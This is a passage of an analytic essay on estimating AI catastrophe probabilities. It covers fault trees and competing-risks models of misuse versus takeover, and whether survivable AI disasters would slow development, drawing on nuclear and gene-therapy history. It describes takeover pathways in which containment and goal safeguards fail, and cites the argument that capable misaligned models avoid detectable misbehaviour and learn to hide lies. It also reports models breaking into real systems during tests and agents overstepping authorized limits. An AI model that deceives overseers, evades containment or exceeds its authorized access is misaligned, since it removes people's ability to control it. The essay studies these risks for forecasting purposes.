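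Their formula for an OR gate is the inclusion-exclusion rule. They note that the plain sum never understates the probability and is accurate for independent events with probabilities below 10%. That suits an engineer who would rather overestimate the danger. A forecaster can treat the sum as an upper bound only if her inputs are the routes' probabilities in the actual world, because the sum of their standalone probabilities can be too low, as it was for the superadditive routes.

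Shared causes have opposite effects on the two gates. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe three backup components that each fail once in a thousand times. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion times. But if 1% of failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a manufacturing flaw, they all fail together about once in 100,000 times, or about 10,000 times as often as a calculation that ignores the shared cause would suggest.

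AI developers rely on backups too. Suppose a terrorist needs to get past both a model's training to refuse dangerous requests and a separate monitoring system, and each fails 10% of the time. Both fail 1% of the time if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the same trick always defeats both. A shared weakness can therefore make a route much more likely, even though a shared cause lowers the total when the routes' probabilities are fixed. A forecaster who assumes independence everywhere may underestimate the probability of every route and also overstate the total those probabilities imply, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

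An engineer could draw the table's shared-cause case by putting "AI progress continues" and "dictatorship or takeover" under an AND gate, which gives 0.5 × 0.52 = 26%. An equivalent tree gives each route its own AND gate and puts "AI progress continues" under both. But if the modeler labels this event "AI progress continues" in one place and "dangerous AI exists" in the other, the software will treat it as two independent events and calculate 28%. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn about this mistake, which counts one event twice under an OR gate and makes a single failure look like two under an AND gate.

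Some fault trees use an exclusive-OR gate, which counts only cases where exactly one of two events happens. This would be wrong for AI catastrophes, because it leaves out futures that contain both. For independent routes with probabilities of 10% and 20%, it gives 26%, which matches the shared-cause total only by coincidence. A better tree includes the condition that separates the routes. One branch is "people can control AI, and there is a dictatorship", and the other is "people cannot control AI, and there is a takeover". Since the two branches cannot both happen, their probabilities add up exactly, to 30% in the earlier example.

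Event trees work in the other direction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that the analyst begins with an initiating event and assigns a probability at each point where the future could branch. The complete paths are mutually exclusive, so the probabilities of the catastrophic paths add up to the total probability of catastrophe. Assigning the probabilities is the hard part, and the paper notes that few methods exist for doing this in AI scenarios.

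*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also divides the future into branches. It considers misaligned AI, misuse, failures within organizations and competitive pressure. It says these routes are not mutually exclusive and doesn't assume they are independent. Its formula for combining the routes is only a placeholder, but it gets an exact expression for the total by separating futures with a civilization-scale catastrophe from those without one. For example, suppose such a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening, and 30% of these catastrophes end in extinction or another permanent loss. That contributes 6%. If another 4% of futures reach a permanent loss gradually, without such a catastrophe, the total is 10%. This is correct however the routes interact, but it doesn't show how much of the 10% comes from misuse or takeover.

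Fault trees usually leave out forestalling. Under what Stamatelatos and colleagues call the No Miracles Rule, an analyst must not assume that an unexpected failure will interrupt a chain of other failures. If a jammed valve would happen to stop a fuel leak, the analyst assumes the valve works normally and the leak continues. A misuse disaster that prevents a takeover is the same kind of lucky failure. A modeler who thinks it is likely enough to matter has to add it explicitly, for example with a NOT gate, or the tree will overstate the risk.

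### A published model of AI takeover

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one route. In their scenario, people build an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans, gains the power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. They put six conditions under an AND gate:

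- Such self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody builds an AI capable of it.
- Attempts to contain the AI fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The model has no probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) shows one way to supply them for a similar chain. It estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened, and one version of its argument reaches about 5% by 2070. Multiplying conditional probabilities like these does not require the steps to be independent.

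Multiplying six separate estimates would be a mistake in Barrett and Baum's model, because some conditions share causes. Review boards, for instance, influence both whether a project builds a self-improving AI and whether it uses any containment. Suppose the boards are equally likely to be weak or strong. If they are weak, there is an 80% chance that somebody builds the AI and an 80% chance that containment fails. If they are strong, both chances are 20%. Each condition has an average probability of 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the correct probability that both happen is 34%, the average of 64% with weak boards and 4% with strong ones.

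The model also has alternatives that cannot both happen. The AI's self-improvement may be a hard takeoff, too fast for people to intervene, or a slower soft takeoff. Barrett and Baum say that limits on takeoff fail if the limits on either kind fail. Suppose a takeoff has a 30% chance of being hard, and the limits would fail in 90% of hard takeoffs and 40% of soft ones. The correct probability of failure is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%. Combining 90% and 40% in an OR gate as if they were independent would give 94%.

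Their description of containment is inconsistent. They first write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but then say that the AI gains decisive power if it takes off *and* nobody contains it. The AND version fits their definition, because either safeguard would be enough to stop the AI. If the limits on takeoff have a 50% chance of failing and the later containment independently has a 20% chance, the overall chance of failure is 10% under AND and 60% under OR.

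Barrett and Baum say they don't know which gate to use in one part of their model. It covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before takeoff, including safe goals and goals that stay stable. If any one measure would be enough, the AI becomes unsafe only when all four fail (an AND gate), but if the AI needs all four, a single failure makes it unsafe (an OR gate). If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the probability that the AI becomes unsafe is about 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the tree. If both versions were equally plausible, the combined probability would be 50%, which hides how widely their results differ.

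To get the total probability of AI catastrophe, a forecaster would have to add misuse to Barrett and Baum's tree under an OR gate at the top. She would need to check for events that appear twice, since the tree already includes sabotage by a rogue member of the development team, which she might also list under misuse. She would also have to change the endpoint, because Barrett and Baum assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself.

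*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* also leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power. Suppose a forecaster accepts its 5% estimate and puts misuse at 10%. If both are occurrence probabilities for the same period and endpoint, the total is between 10% and 15%, depending on how much the two overlap. The uncertainty about the 5% matters far more than the overlap, since the paper's low and high estimates for its premises give results from about 1% to about 40%. At 40%, the total would be between 40% and 50%.

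## Adding time: which catastrophe comes first

Inclusion-exclusion gives the chance that at least one catastrophe happens by a given date, but not the chance that misuse comes before takeover, which depends on when each danger is greatest. Researchers use the competing-risks model to answer such questions, following a patient or a machine until the first failure. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, describe the data for each patient as the time of the first event and its cause. For AI, these are the date of the first terminal catastrophe and the route that caused it.

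### Hazards and survival

ASTM's *E3159 21*, an engineering standard, gives the example of a tire, which may fail because something sharp punctures it, because it wears out or because it was badly made. The first of these to happen ends the tire's life. *Weibull*, from an engineering handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares the possible failures to runners in a race, each unaffected by the others' progress. If failures are independent in this way, a machine's hazard is the sum of its parts' hazards, and its chance of still working is the product of their chances of still working.

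*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In its example, the hazard is 0.01 a month, which means a roughly 1% chance of losing control in each month that humans still have it. Over a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.12, but the probability of catastrophe is about 11% rather than 12%, because control lost in March cannot be lost again in June.

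The exact figure comes from dividing the year into *n* equal parts. The chance of surviving each part is about 1 − 0.12/*n*, so the chance of surviving them all is about (1 − 0.12/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As the parts get shorter, this approaches *e*<sup>−0.12</sup>, or 88.7%, where *e* is about 2.718. In general, a cumulative hazard *H* gives a survival probability of *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, whether the hazard is steady or changes from month to month.

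With two routes, let *h*<sub>M</sub> and *h*<sub>T</sub> be the hazards of misuse and takeover, and let *H*<sub>M</sub>(*t*) and *H*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) be the amounts accumulated by time *t*. The chance that neither catastrophe has happened by then is

S(*t*) = *e*<sup>−(*H*<sub>M</sub>(*t*) + *H*<sub>T</sub>(*t*))</sup>

and the total risk is 1 − S(*t*).

Misuse can cause the first catastrophe in a given week only if nothing has happened before that week. To find its first-cause probability, we therefore take each short interval of time, multiply the misuse hazard by the chance that the world has survived so far, and add up the results:

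F<sub>M</sub>(*t*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*t*</sup> *h*<sub>M</sub>(*u*) S(*u*) d*u*

Statisticians call this the cumulative incidence of misuse. It also depends on the takeover hazard, through S(*u*), so the misuse hazard alone is not enough to calculate the probability that misuse comes first.

In *Understanding competing risks*, Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011) recommend thinking of the model as a two-step simulation. The sum of the hazards determines when the first event happens, and their relative sizes at that moment determine which event it is. This avoids the difficulty Bernoulli faced, because the model assumes only that each event was possible before any had happened.

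### Misuse at 1% a year and takeover at 2%

Suppose the hazard of a misuse catastrophe is 1% a year and the hazard of takeover is 2% a year, both for 20 years, and neither route affects the other. Imagine 10,000 such worlds. In the first year, about 100 suffer a misuse catastrophe and 200 a takeover. In the second year the numbers fall to 97 and 194, because only 9,700 worlds are still at risk. After 20 years about 5,440 worlds remain. Using time steps shorter than a year brings this closer to the exact figure of 5,488, since the cumulative hazard is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and *e*<sup>−0.6</sup> is 0.5488. The total risk over the 20 years is therefore 45.1%.

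The takeover hazard is always twice the misuse hazard, so takeover comes first in two thirds of the worlds that suffer a catastrophe. For constant hazards, Koller and colleagues give the formula

F<sub>M</sub>(*t*) = *h*<sub>M</sub> / (*h*<sub>M</sub> + *h*<sub>T</sub>) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*h*<sub>M</sub> + *h*<sub>T</sub>)*t*</sup>)

which here is one third of 45.1%, or 15.0%. Takeover gets the other 30.1%. For the standalone probabilities, we leave out the other route's hazard, which gives 1 − *e*<sup>−0.2</sup> = 18.1% for misuse and 1 − *e*<sup>−0.4</sup> = 33.0% for takeover.

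| Probability over 20 years | Misuse | Takeover | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 18.1% | 33.0% | 51.1% |
| First-cause | 15.0% | 30.1% | 45.1% |

Both rows use the same hazards, which is correct only because neither route affects the other. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) distinguishes an event's hazard in a hypothetical world without competing events from its hazard in the actual world among people who have had neither the event nor a competing one. These hazards could differ for AI if, for example, a survivable misuse disaster changed how governments treated AI companies.

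### What preemption changes

The standalone probabilities add up to 6 points more than the total probability of catastrophe because they double-count the futures in which both catastrophes would happen within the 20 years if neither could stop the other. There are about 6 such futures in every 100. Takeover comes first in 3.1 of them and misuse in 2.9. The split is nearly even, although takeover has twice the hazard, because these futures include only cases where both catastrophes fall within the 20 years, and each is about as likely to come early in that period as late.

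A takeover rules out a later misuse catastrophe, which lowers the probability of one from 18.1% to 15.0%. In the same way, a misuse catastrophe lowers the probability of takeover from 33.0% to 30.1%. A forecaster can therefore lower her estimate for misuse to 15%, but not her estimate of the total risk, because each of those 6 futures still contains a terminal catastrophe.

If the takeover hazard rose from 2% to 10% a year, the probability that misuse causes the first catastrophe would fall from 15.0% to 8.1%, but the total risk would rise from 45.1% to 88.9%. Someone who watched only the misuse figure could wrongly conclude that the situation was improving.

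Two events are semi-competing risks when only one of them preempts the other. *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (2022) gives the example of a heart attack and death. Death rules out a later heart attack, but a person can still die after a heart attack. Misuse and takeover would be semi-competing if every misuse catastrophe were a dictatorship whose rulers could still lose control of their AI systems.

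With the same hazards, the occurrence probability of takeover would then be 33.0%, because a dictatorship would not prevent one. Misuse would stay at 15.0%, since nobody can use AI to set up a dictatorship once AI systems are in charge. The two add up to 48.0%, which is 2.9 points more than the total, because the 2.9% of futures in which a dictatorship precedes a takeover are counted twice.

### When each danger is greatest

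Constant hazards are convenient but not very realistic. A terrorist may need only a moderately capable AI system to design a weapon, while a takeover probably needs a much more capable one, so misuse could be the greater danger early on and takeover later. In the following table, the cumulative hazards over 20 years are always 0.2 for misuse and 0.4 for takeover, and only the timing varies.

| Timing over 20 years | Misuse first | Takeover first | Total |
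|---|---|---|---|
| Both hazards constant | 15.0% | 30.1% | 45.1% |
| Misuse hazard falls steadily from 2% a year to zero; takeover hazard rises steadily from zero to 4% | 17.1% | 28.0% | 45.1% |
| Misuse possible only in the first decade, takeover only in the second | 18.1% | 27.0% | 45.1% |
| Takeover possible only in the first decade, misuse only in the second | 12.2% | 33.0% | 45.1% |

(The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

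The total depends only on how much hazard accumulates, so it is the same in every row. The order matters only in the 6 futures out of 100 where both catastrophes would otherwise happen. Two forecasters who agree about the total and about how dangerous each route is could differ by up to 6 percentage points on the chance that misuse comes first, because they disagree about timing.

Some recent models put most of the takeover danger late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff, a period in which AI rapidly becomes much more capable. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows development down, a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and places three quarters of that hazard in the last three months. This implies a 29% chance that catastrophe happens before those months and a 46% chance that it happens during them. A world that got through the earlier part safely would still face a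 65% chance in the last three months. If misuse were dangerous throughout the takeoff, much of that danger would come before most of the takeover hazard.

The modelers chose these numbers as inputs, so the numbers are not evidence that takeover danger comes late. It is reasonable to assume that the hazard of takeover rises with capability, but the hazard of misuse may rise too, since more capable systems could help people build worse weapons.

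Calendar time may be the wrong measure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* divides the hazard into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard accumulates every month that a model of a given capability is deployed, because longer use gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock*, each contributes half of the hazard. Ten years with several large jumps in capability would then be more dangerous than ten years with only the first year's models, and "2% a year" could only be an average.

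### Treating another catastrophe as censoring

Medical researchers often lose track of patients because a study ends or a patient moves away, so they don't know whether the disease came back later. Statisticians call this censoring. They usually handle it with the Kaplan-Meier method, which drops the patient from the calculation at the last contact and assumes that the patient's later risk was the same as that of the patients still in the study.

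This is reasonable for someone who moved away, but not for someone who died of another cause. Austin and Fine (2017), in *Accounting for competing risks in randomized controlled trials*, point out that watching for longer would never reveal a death from heart disease in a patient who has already died of cancer. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, analyzed a registry of 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disorder that can lead to blood cancer. One was alive without cancer when last seen at 509 months old, and another died without cancer at 522 months. The Kaplan-Meier method treats both as censored, although only the first could still get cancer.

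A forecaster can make the same mistake with simulated futures. Suppose she simulates 10 futures to estimate the risk of misuse. Takeover ends 5 of them in year 5, misuse ends 1 in year 10, and the other 4 reach year 20 safely. Misuse caused the catastrophe in 1 of the 10 futures, so its first-cause probability is 10%. If she treats the takeovers as censoring, she gets 1 out of 5, or 20%, because she is assuming that misuse would have been as common in the 5 takeover futures as in the other 5. Her estimate then amounts to 2 misuse catastrophes in 10 futures, one of which takes place in a world that AI systems already control.

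In the main example, this error gives 18.1% for misuse instead of 15.0%, and 33.0% for takeover instead of 30.1%. The higher figures are the standalone probabilities. The calculation estimates these well if the routes are independent, which such records cannot establish. The error is in reporting them as the chances that misuse and takeover will actually happen.

The error grows as the competing danger grows. With a takeover hazard of 10% a year, the method still gives 18.1% for misuse, more than twice the correct 8.1%. Medical data show a similar pattern. *Kaplan-Meier survival analysis overestimates cumulative incidence of health-related events* (2017) combined 55 studies and found that the method's estimates were on average 1.41 times as high as the correct ones. The ratio was 2.36 in studies where competing events were common.

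Experts make this mistake regularly. Austin and Fine found 31 trials in leading medical journals in which competing risks could occur. Of these, 24 reported a Kaplan-Meier analysis, and only 5 reported using cumulative incidence. AI forecasters rarely have data to analyze, but they can make the same mistake by asking an expert how likely takeover is "if nothing else goes wrong first" and then publishing the answer as the probability of takeover.

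A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and keep lost worlds in the count, dividing each year's misuse catastrophes by the number of worlds that have not had one, including those where a takeover has happened. In the main example, this rate would fall from 1% a year to about 0.65% after 20 years, even though misuse stays just as dangerous in every world still at risk. Statisticians sometimes calculate this rate, the subdistribution hazard, on purpose because it leads directly to the first-cause probability, but a decline in it does not mean that anyone has made misuse harder.

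### The choice of period

With the same hazards of 1% and 2% a year, the results depend heavily on how far ahead the forecast extends:

| Period | Sum of standalone probabilities | Total risk | Misuse first | Takeover first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 14.4% | 13.9% | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| 20 years | 51.1% | 45.1% | 15.0% | 30.1% |
| 50 years | 102.6% | 77.7% | 25.9% | 51.8% |
| 100 years | 149.7% | 95.0% | 31.7% | 63.3% |

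The gap between the sum and the total grows from half a percentage point over 5 years to 25 points over 50 years. The 50-year sum is obviously wrong because it exceeds 100%, but the 20-year sum is also too high and still looks plausible.

In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 25.9% in the first 10 years, and the next 10 add only 19.2 points, so halving the period from 20 years to 10 cuts the risk by less than half. The second decade adds less because about a quarter of worlds have already had a catastrophe by then. The remaining worlds face the same 25.9% chance as before.

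If the hazards stay constant forever, each standalone probability approaches 100%, while the first-cause probabilities approach one third and two thirds, the routes' shares of the total hazard. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) derives the same result for AI agents that keep attempting a task until they complete it, stop safely or do something outside their authorized limits.

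When the number of attempts is limited, the probability of each outcome depends on its chance per attempt as well as its likelihood relative to the others. Suppose an agent is as likely to overstep its limits as to complete the task, and keeps trying until it does one or the other. If each outcome has a 1% chance per attempt, the agent oversteps in about 9% of runs limited to ten attempts. If each has a 10% chance, it oversteps in about 45%. Similarly, a forecaster who says only that takeover is twice as likely as misuse hasn't given the probability of either.

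Catastrophe is not inevitable if the hazards fall fast enough. If the combined hazard started at 3% a year and halved every decade, it would add up to about 0.43 over all future time, and the total risk would never exceed 35%. The 95% in the last row of the table therefore depends on assuming that AI will be as dangerous in a century as it is now.

The forecast period can change which route looks worse. Suppose misuse is possible only in the first decade and takeover only in the second. A ten-year forecast then gives 18.1% for misuse and 0% for takeover, while a twenty-year forecast still gives 18.1% for misuse but 27.0% for takeover. An official who saw only the ten-year forecast might spend nothing on preventing takeover.

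Published estimates often cover periods that are hard to compare. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes its main estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, which gives a 75% probability of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff. As a lower case it uses 25%, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The paper points out that the first estimate should be higher than the second because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens, while the second also covers futures where it doesn't. A forecaster could accept both estimates if she thought that a full-speed takeoff had a one-in-three chance of happening by 2100 and that misaligned AI would not take over without one.

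## Judging whether a survivable AI disaster would slow development

The calculations of which catastrophe comes first assumed that neither route affects the other's hazard. Forestalling breaks that assumption. If an AI-designed virus killed 50,000 people and governments then halted work on more powerful models, the hazard of takeover would fall. A forecaster who lowers her estimate of takeover for this reason is relying on four steps:

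- A disaster happens while people can still stop AI from becoming too capable to control.
- The public and its leaders blame the disaster on AI.
- Governments restrict frontier development, which is work on the most capable models.
- The restriction binds rival countries and lasts.

An earlier example supposed that misuse disasters halved the probability of takeover from 20% to 10%, which is a demanding assumption. Even if a restriction that met all these conditions eliminated the risk of takeover, there would need to be a 50% chance that all four steps happened. If the steps were equally likely, each would need about an 84% chance given the ones before it, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. If each had a 50% chance instead, all four would happen about 6% of the time, and the probability of takeover would fall only from 20% to a little under 19%. These calculations assume that a restriction would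 make later AI safe, which is a separate question.

### How accidents could lead to a ban

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive AI, one of which is a worldwide ban on research that would make AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. They see serious obstacles to this. People don't agree that AI is so dangerous, governments and companies want the benefits of more capable AI, and any developer that stops has to worry that its rivals won't. An accident could convince people of the danger and help rivals coordinate by giving them something obvious to ban, such as the capability that caused it.

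Bigger accidents are more likely to bring about a ban but less likely to happen. If AI killed half of humanity, the survivors would surely ban it, whereas a tiny accident would probably change nothing. Cappelen and colleagues put no numbers on this tradeoff, but invented ones show how it works:

| Largest AI disaster | Chance that it happens | Chance that it then leads to a ban | Chance of both |
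|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of deaths | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Millions of deaths | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Half of humanity | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% |

The total chance of a ban is 2.5%, and most of it comes from medium-sized disasters. A disaster occurs in 35.5% of these futures, but only about 7% of those get a ban, because most of the disasters are small. Someone who imagines half of humanity dying may well overestimate the chance that a disaster would lead to a ban.

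Size matters, but AI must also clearly have caused the accident, and there must be no easy way to prevent a repeat. People will be tempted to blame human error, or to suppose that developers can remove the feature that went wrong. Even very large harms don't always lead to bans. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor polluting devices in general. However, Cappelen and colleagues think a near-accident might be enough if people only narrowly stopped an AI system from doing something horrible.

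The ban they have in mind must protect humanity for thousands of years, and they admit that no accident has held back a technology for nearly that long. For a forecast that ends in 2100, a restriction would only have to last until then.

### Disasters caused by weaker AI

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) are less hopeful in *Will there be warning shots?*. They believe a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would win before anybody could react. A disaster that people survive will therefore almost certainly come from a weaker system, and the response to it may miss the real danger. In their example, a terrorist tricks an AI model into helping with a bioweapon. AI companies could reply that a smarter model would have seen through the trick, or that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics, and either argument would speed up development.

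In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith gives another reason why early incidents may not lead to action. A weak misaligned system will often misbehave where people can catch and correct it, but a more capable one can predict which attempts would fail and avoid them. Incidents could therefore become rarer as systems become more dangerous, and people might think they had solved the problem. Some fixes would encourage this mistake, since penalizing a model for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people detect.

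These arguments are about misaligned AI. A misuse disaster does not require an AI system to make a clumsy bid for power, and terrorists could probably cause one with a much weaker model than a takeover would require. It could therefore easily happen before AI was capable of a takeover. But governments could respond sensibly without slowing frontier development. They could require laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA, or keep the public from using the best models, as in the "hot mess" scenario, while developers continued to work on stronger systems in private.

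People may also never find out that AI was involved. After a pandemic, investigators would have to show that somebody had engineered the virus, and then that an AI model had helped. The only evidence of the model's help might be a company's records of its users' conversations. If the attackers ran a freely available model on their own computers, there might be no evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as a warning that the world failed to act on. Before the pandemic, some experts already worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more contagious. Afterwards, experts could not rule out that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. Few researchers do this work and it has brought little benefit, so a ban would have sacrificed little. Yet in August 2025 the research continued around the world, largely unrestricted. Yudkowsky and Soares concede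 in a note that the US government by then seemed inclined to stop funding it, though other countries had done little to coordinate.

A partial response in one country, five years after a pandemic that killed millions, is not encouraging. But nobody has established where COVID came from, so the pandemic does not meet Cappelen and colleagues' condition that the cause be clear. It is good evidence about disasters with disputed origins, which an AI-assisted pandemic could easily have, but weaker evidence about a disaster that everyone agrees AI caused.

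Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a minor AI disaster could provoke a harsh response against superintelligence research, even if the AI involved was nowhere near superintelligent. They cite the US invasion of Iraq as a precedent. The September 11 attackers had been based mainly in Afghanistan, but some US officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Similarly, politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster to justify a ban. On this account, the effect of a disaster depends heavily on what people in government want beforehand.

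The hardest condition to meet may be that the disaster has no easy fix. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. AI developers usually cannot trace a model's misbehavior to a cause like this, so they retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares see this inability as a reason to stop development. But it may also reduce the political pressure to stop, because a company can offer retraining as a fix after almost any incident.

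### Nuclear power after three accidents

Nuclear power offers the best data on how accidents affect a technology's development. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down without injuring anyone. Cappelen and colleagues write that the United States has not built a nuclear plant from scratch since, which would be a very large effect for such a small accident. But builders started two new reactors in Georgia in 2013, and both now produce power. Cappelen and colleagues also attribute to the accident a gap in construction that began two years earlier. According to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, no reactor construction started in the country between 1977 and 2013.

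Hultman and Koomey point out in *Three Mile Island* (2013) that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident. They had examined the causes earlier in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011). The last order came in 1978, and utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7% a year to 3%, interest rates were rising toward 20%, and utilities already had much more capacity than they needed. New safety rules after the accident did raise costs and delay plants under construction, but Hultman and Koomey are convinced that the other causes together mattered more to whether utilities ordered new reactors.

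Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, take the opposite view, that the Three Mile Island accident halted the growth of the US fleet by turning the public against nuclear power. This is hard to reconcile with the timing of reactor orders. The accident could have prevented a later recovery, but nobody knows whether one would have happened. The accident seems to have had little effect in other countries. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, studied 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that it did not reduce construction starts worldwide.

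The Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Csereklyei finds that the accident reduced nuclear reactor construction worldwide, and that the effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. Her data stop 23 years after the accident, so the upper end of that range must involve some extrapolation.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) estimates Chernobyl's effect by comparing how fast 34 countries added reactors, net of closures, before and after the accident. Depending on the method, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year afterwards. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, the average fall was 0.7 to 1.2 a year, or about 10 to 18 reactors a year in total. In the other 19 countries, the average fall was at most 0.3 a year, and one method found no fall.

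These estimates probably overstate Chernobyl's effect. Makarin and colleagues count reactors in operation, and a reactor often takes a decade or more to plan and build. Many reactors that would have opened in the late 1980s never did because utilities had stopped ordering them in the 1970s. Comparing the years before and after 1986 counts that shortfall as an effect of the accident. Part of the effect must be real, though, because an accident can also delay plants already under construction. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, finds that longer construction delays in democracies drove the decline.

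Several countries changed their laws or plans after an accident, and some changed them back:

- **Sweden** held a referendum after Three Mile Island that led to a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010. The government nevertheless allowed new plants to start up, and after Chernobyl it did not speed up the phase-out.
- **Italy** voted in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and shut all four of its plants.
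- **Finland** halted its plans for a new reactor after Chernobyl but was building one by 2005.
- **Germany** decided in 2000 to phase out nuclear power and later extended the lives of its reactors. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, it passed a law to close them, and the last ones shut in 2023.

Fukushima had little effect on some other countries. Makarin and colleagues cite Gallup polls in which US support for nuclear power fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, but construction of the reactors in Georgia began midway through that period. Eight years after the accident, 51 reactors were under construction worldwide, only five of them in the United States or in western and central Europe.

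Part of the explanation for Chernobyl's effect resembles the story about Iraq. Fossil-fuel companies had opposed nuclear power since the 1950s. After Chernobyl they gave more money to US politicians, and members of Congress who received more of it became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions spoke against it much more often. Makarin and colleagues conclude that these groups exploited the public's fear. AI has no obvious rival industry that would profit from a ban, and the richest companies involved would lobby against one.

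For AI, the most worrying result is the difference between democracies and other countries. An accident that slowed frontier development in the United States but not in China might leave the risk of takeover about the same, or increase it if the developers who continued were less careful. A country that builds no reactors can at least prevent meltdowns on its own territory, and it can burn coal or gas instead, whereas a government that gave up frontier AI might fear falling behind its rivals for good. Judging by the nuclear record, a disaster clearly caused by AI would probably lead some democracies to impose new restrictions, but there is much less reason to expect rival powers to adopt them too and keep them for decades.

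### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger's death

Gene therapy provides a precedent on a smaller scale. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy for an inherited liver disorder. The US Food and Drug Administration stopped the gene therapy trials at the university's institute in January 2000, and regulators tightened supervision of other trials.

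His death meets the conditions for a strong response better than most accidents do. The cause was clear, and researchers could not fix the problem by correcting a small error, because his immune system had reacted to the virus that carried the gene. Yet the restriction applied mainly to one institution. In April 2000, seven months after the death, doctors in Paris reported that they had successfully used gene therapy to treat children born without working immune systems.

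Nobody can tell how much Gelsinger's death delayed gene therapy. People sometimes say it set the field back by a decade or more, and the United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. But many early treatments did not work, and some of the children in the Paris trial later developed leukemia from theirs. The slowdown happened without a ban, because investors, hospitals and researchers became more cautious. The same could happen with AI if insurers or customers lost confidence in it, though a company that expected its rivals to overtake it would have a strong reason to continue.

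### What slowed AI development in 2026

Events in 2026 provided a small test of the four steps. In April, although no disaster had happened, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected organizations that would use it for defense, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) mentions this as background to a poll. Two months after the restriction, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards.

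According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The order shows that a government can quickly take a leading model off the market without a new law. It is little help in predicting how long a government would keep up such a restriction, or whether it would also stop a company from training the next model. Because export controls mainly limit what foreigners can obtain, their use here is also weak evidence of how officials would react to an accident.

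Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done similar things.

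AI had clearly caused these break-ins, and they happened early enough for people to act. But the harm was far too small to count as a disaster, and a company can promise to correct a human error like a misconfigured test. Frontier development did not stop, and by November 18 Google had released four models in seven weeks.

OpenAI did shelve a model release in the same period. Reuters reported in September that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its next release was delayed by roughly a month. The company was responding to test results rather than to harm in the outside world, which suggests that companies can slow down without a disaster, at least briefly.

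None of these events is known to have stopped a company from training a stronger model. They are poor evidence about what would happen after 50,000 deaths, because none came close to that toll. But they are some evidence that the first clear signs of AI escaping its limits would not be enough to halt development.

### Polls on a pause

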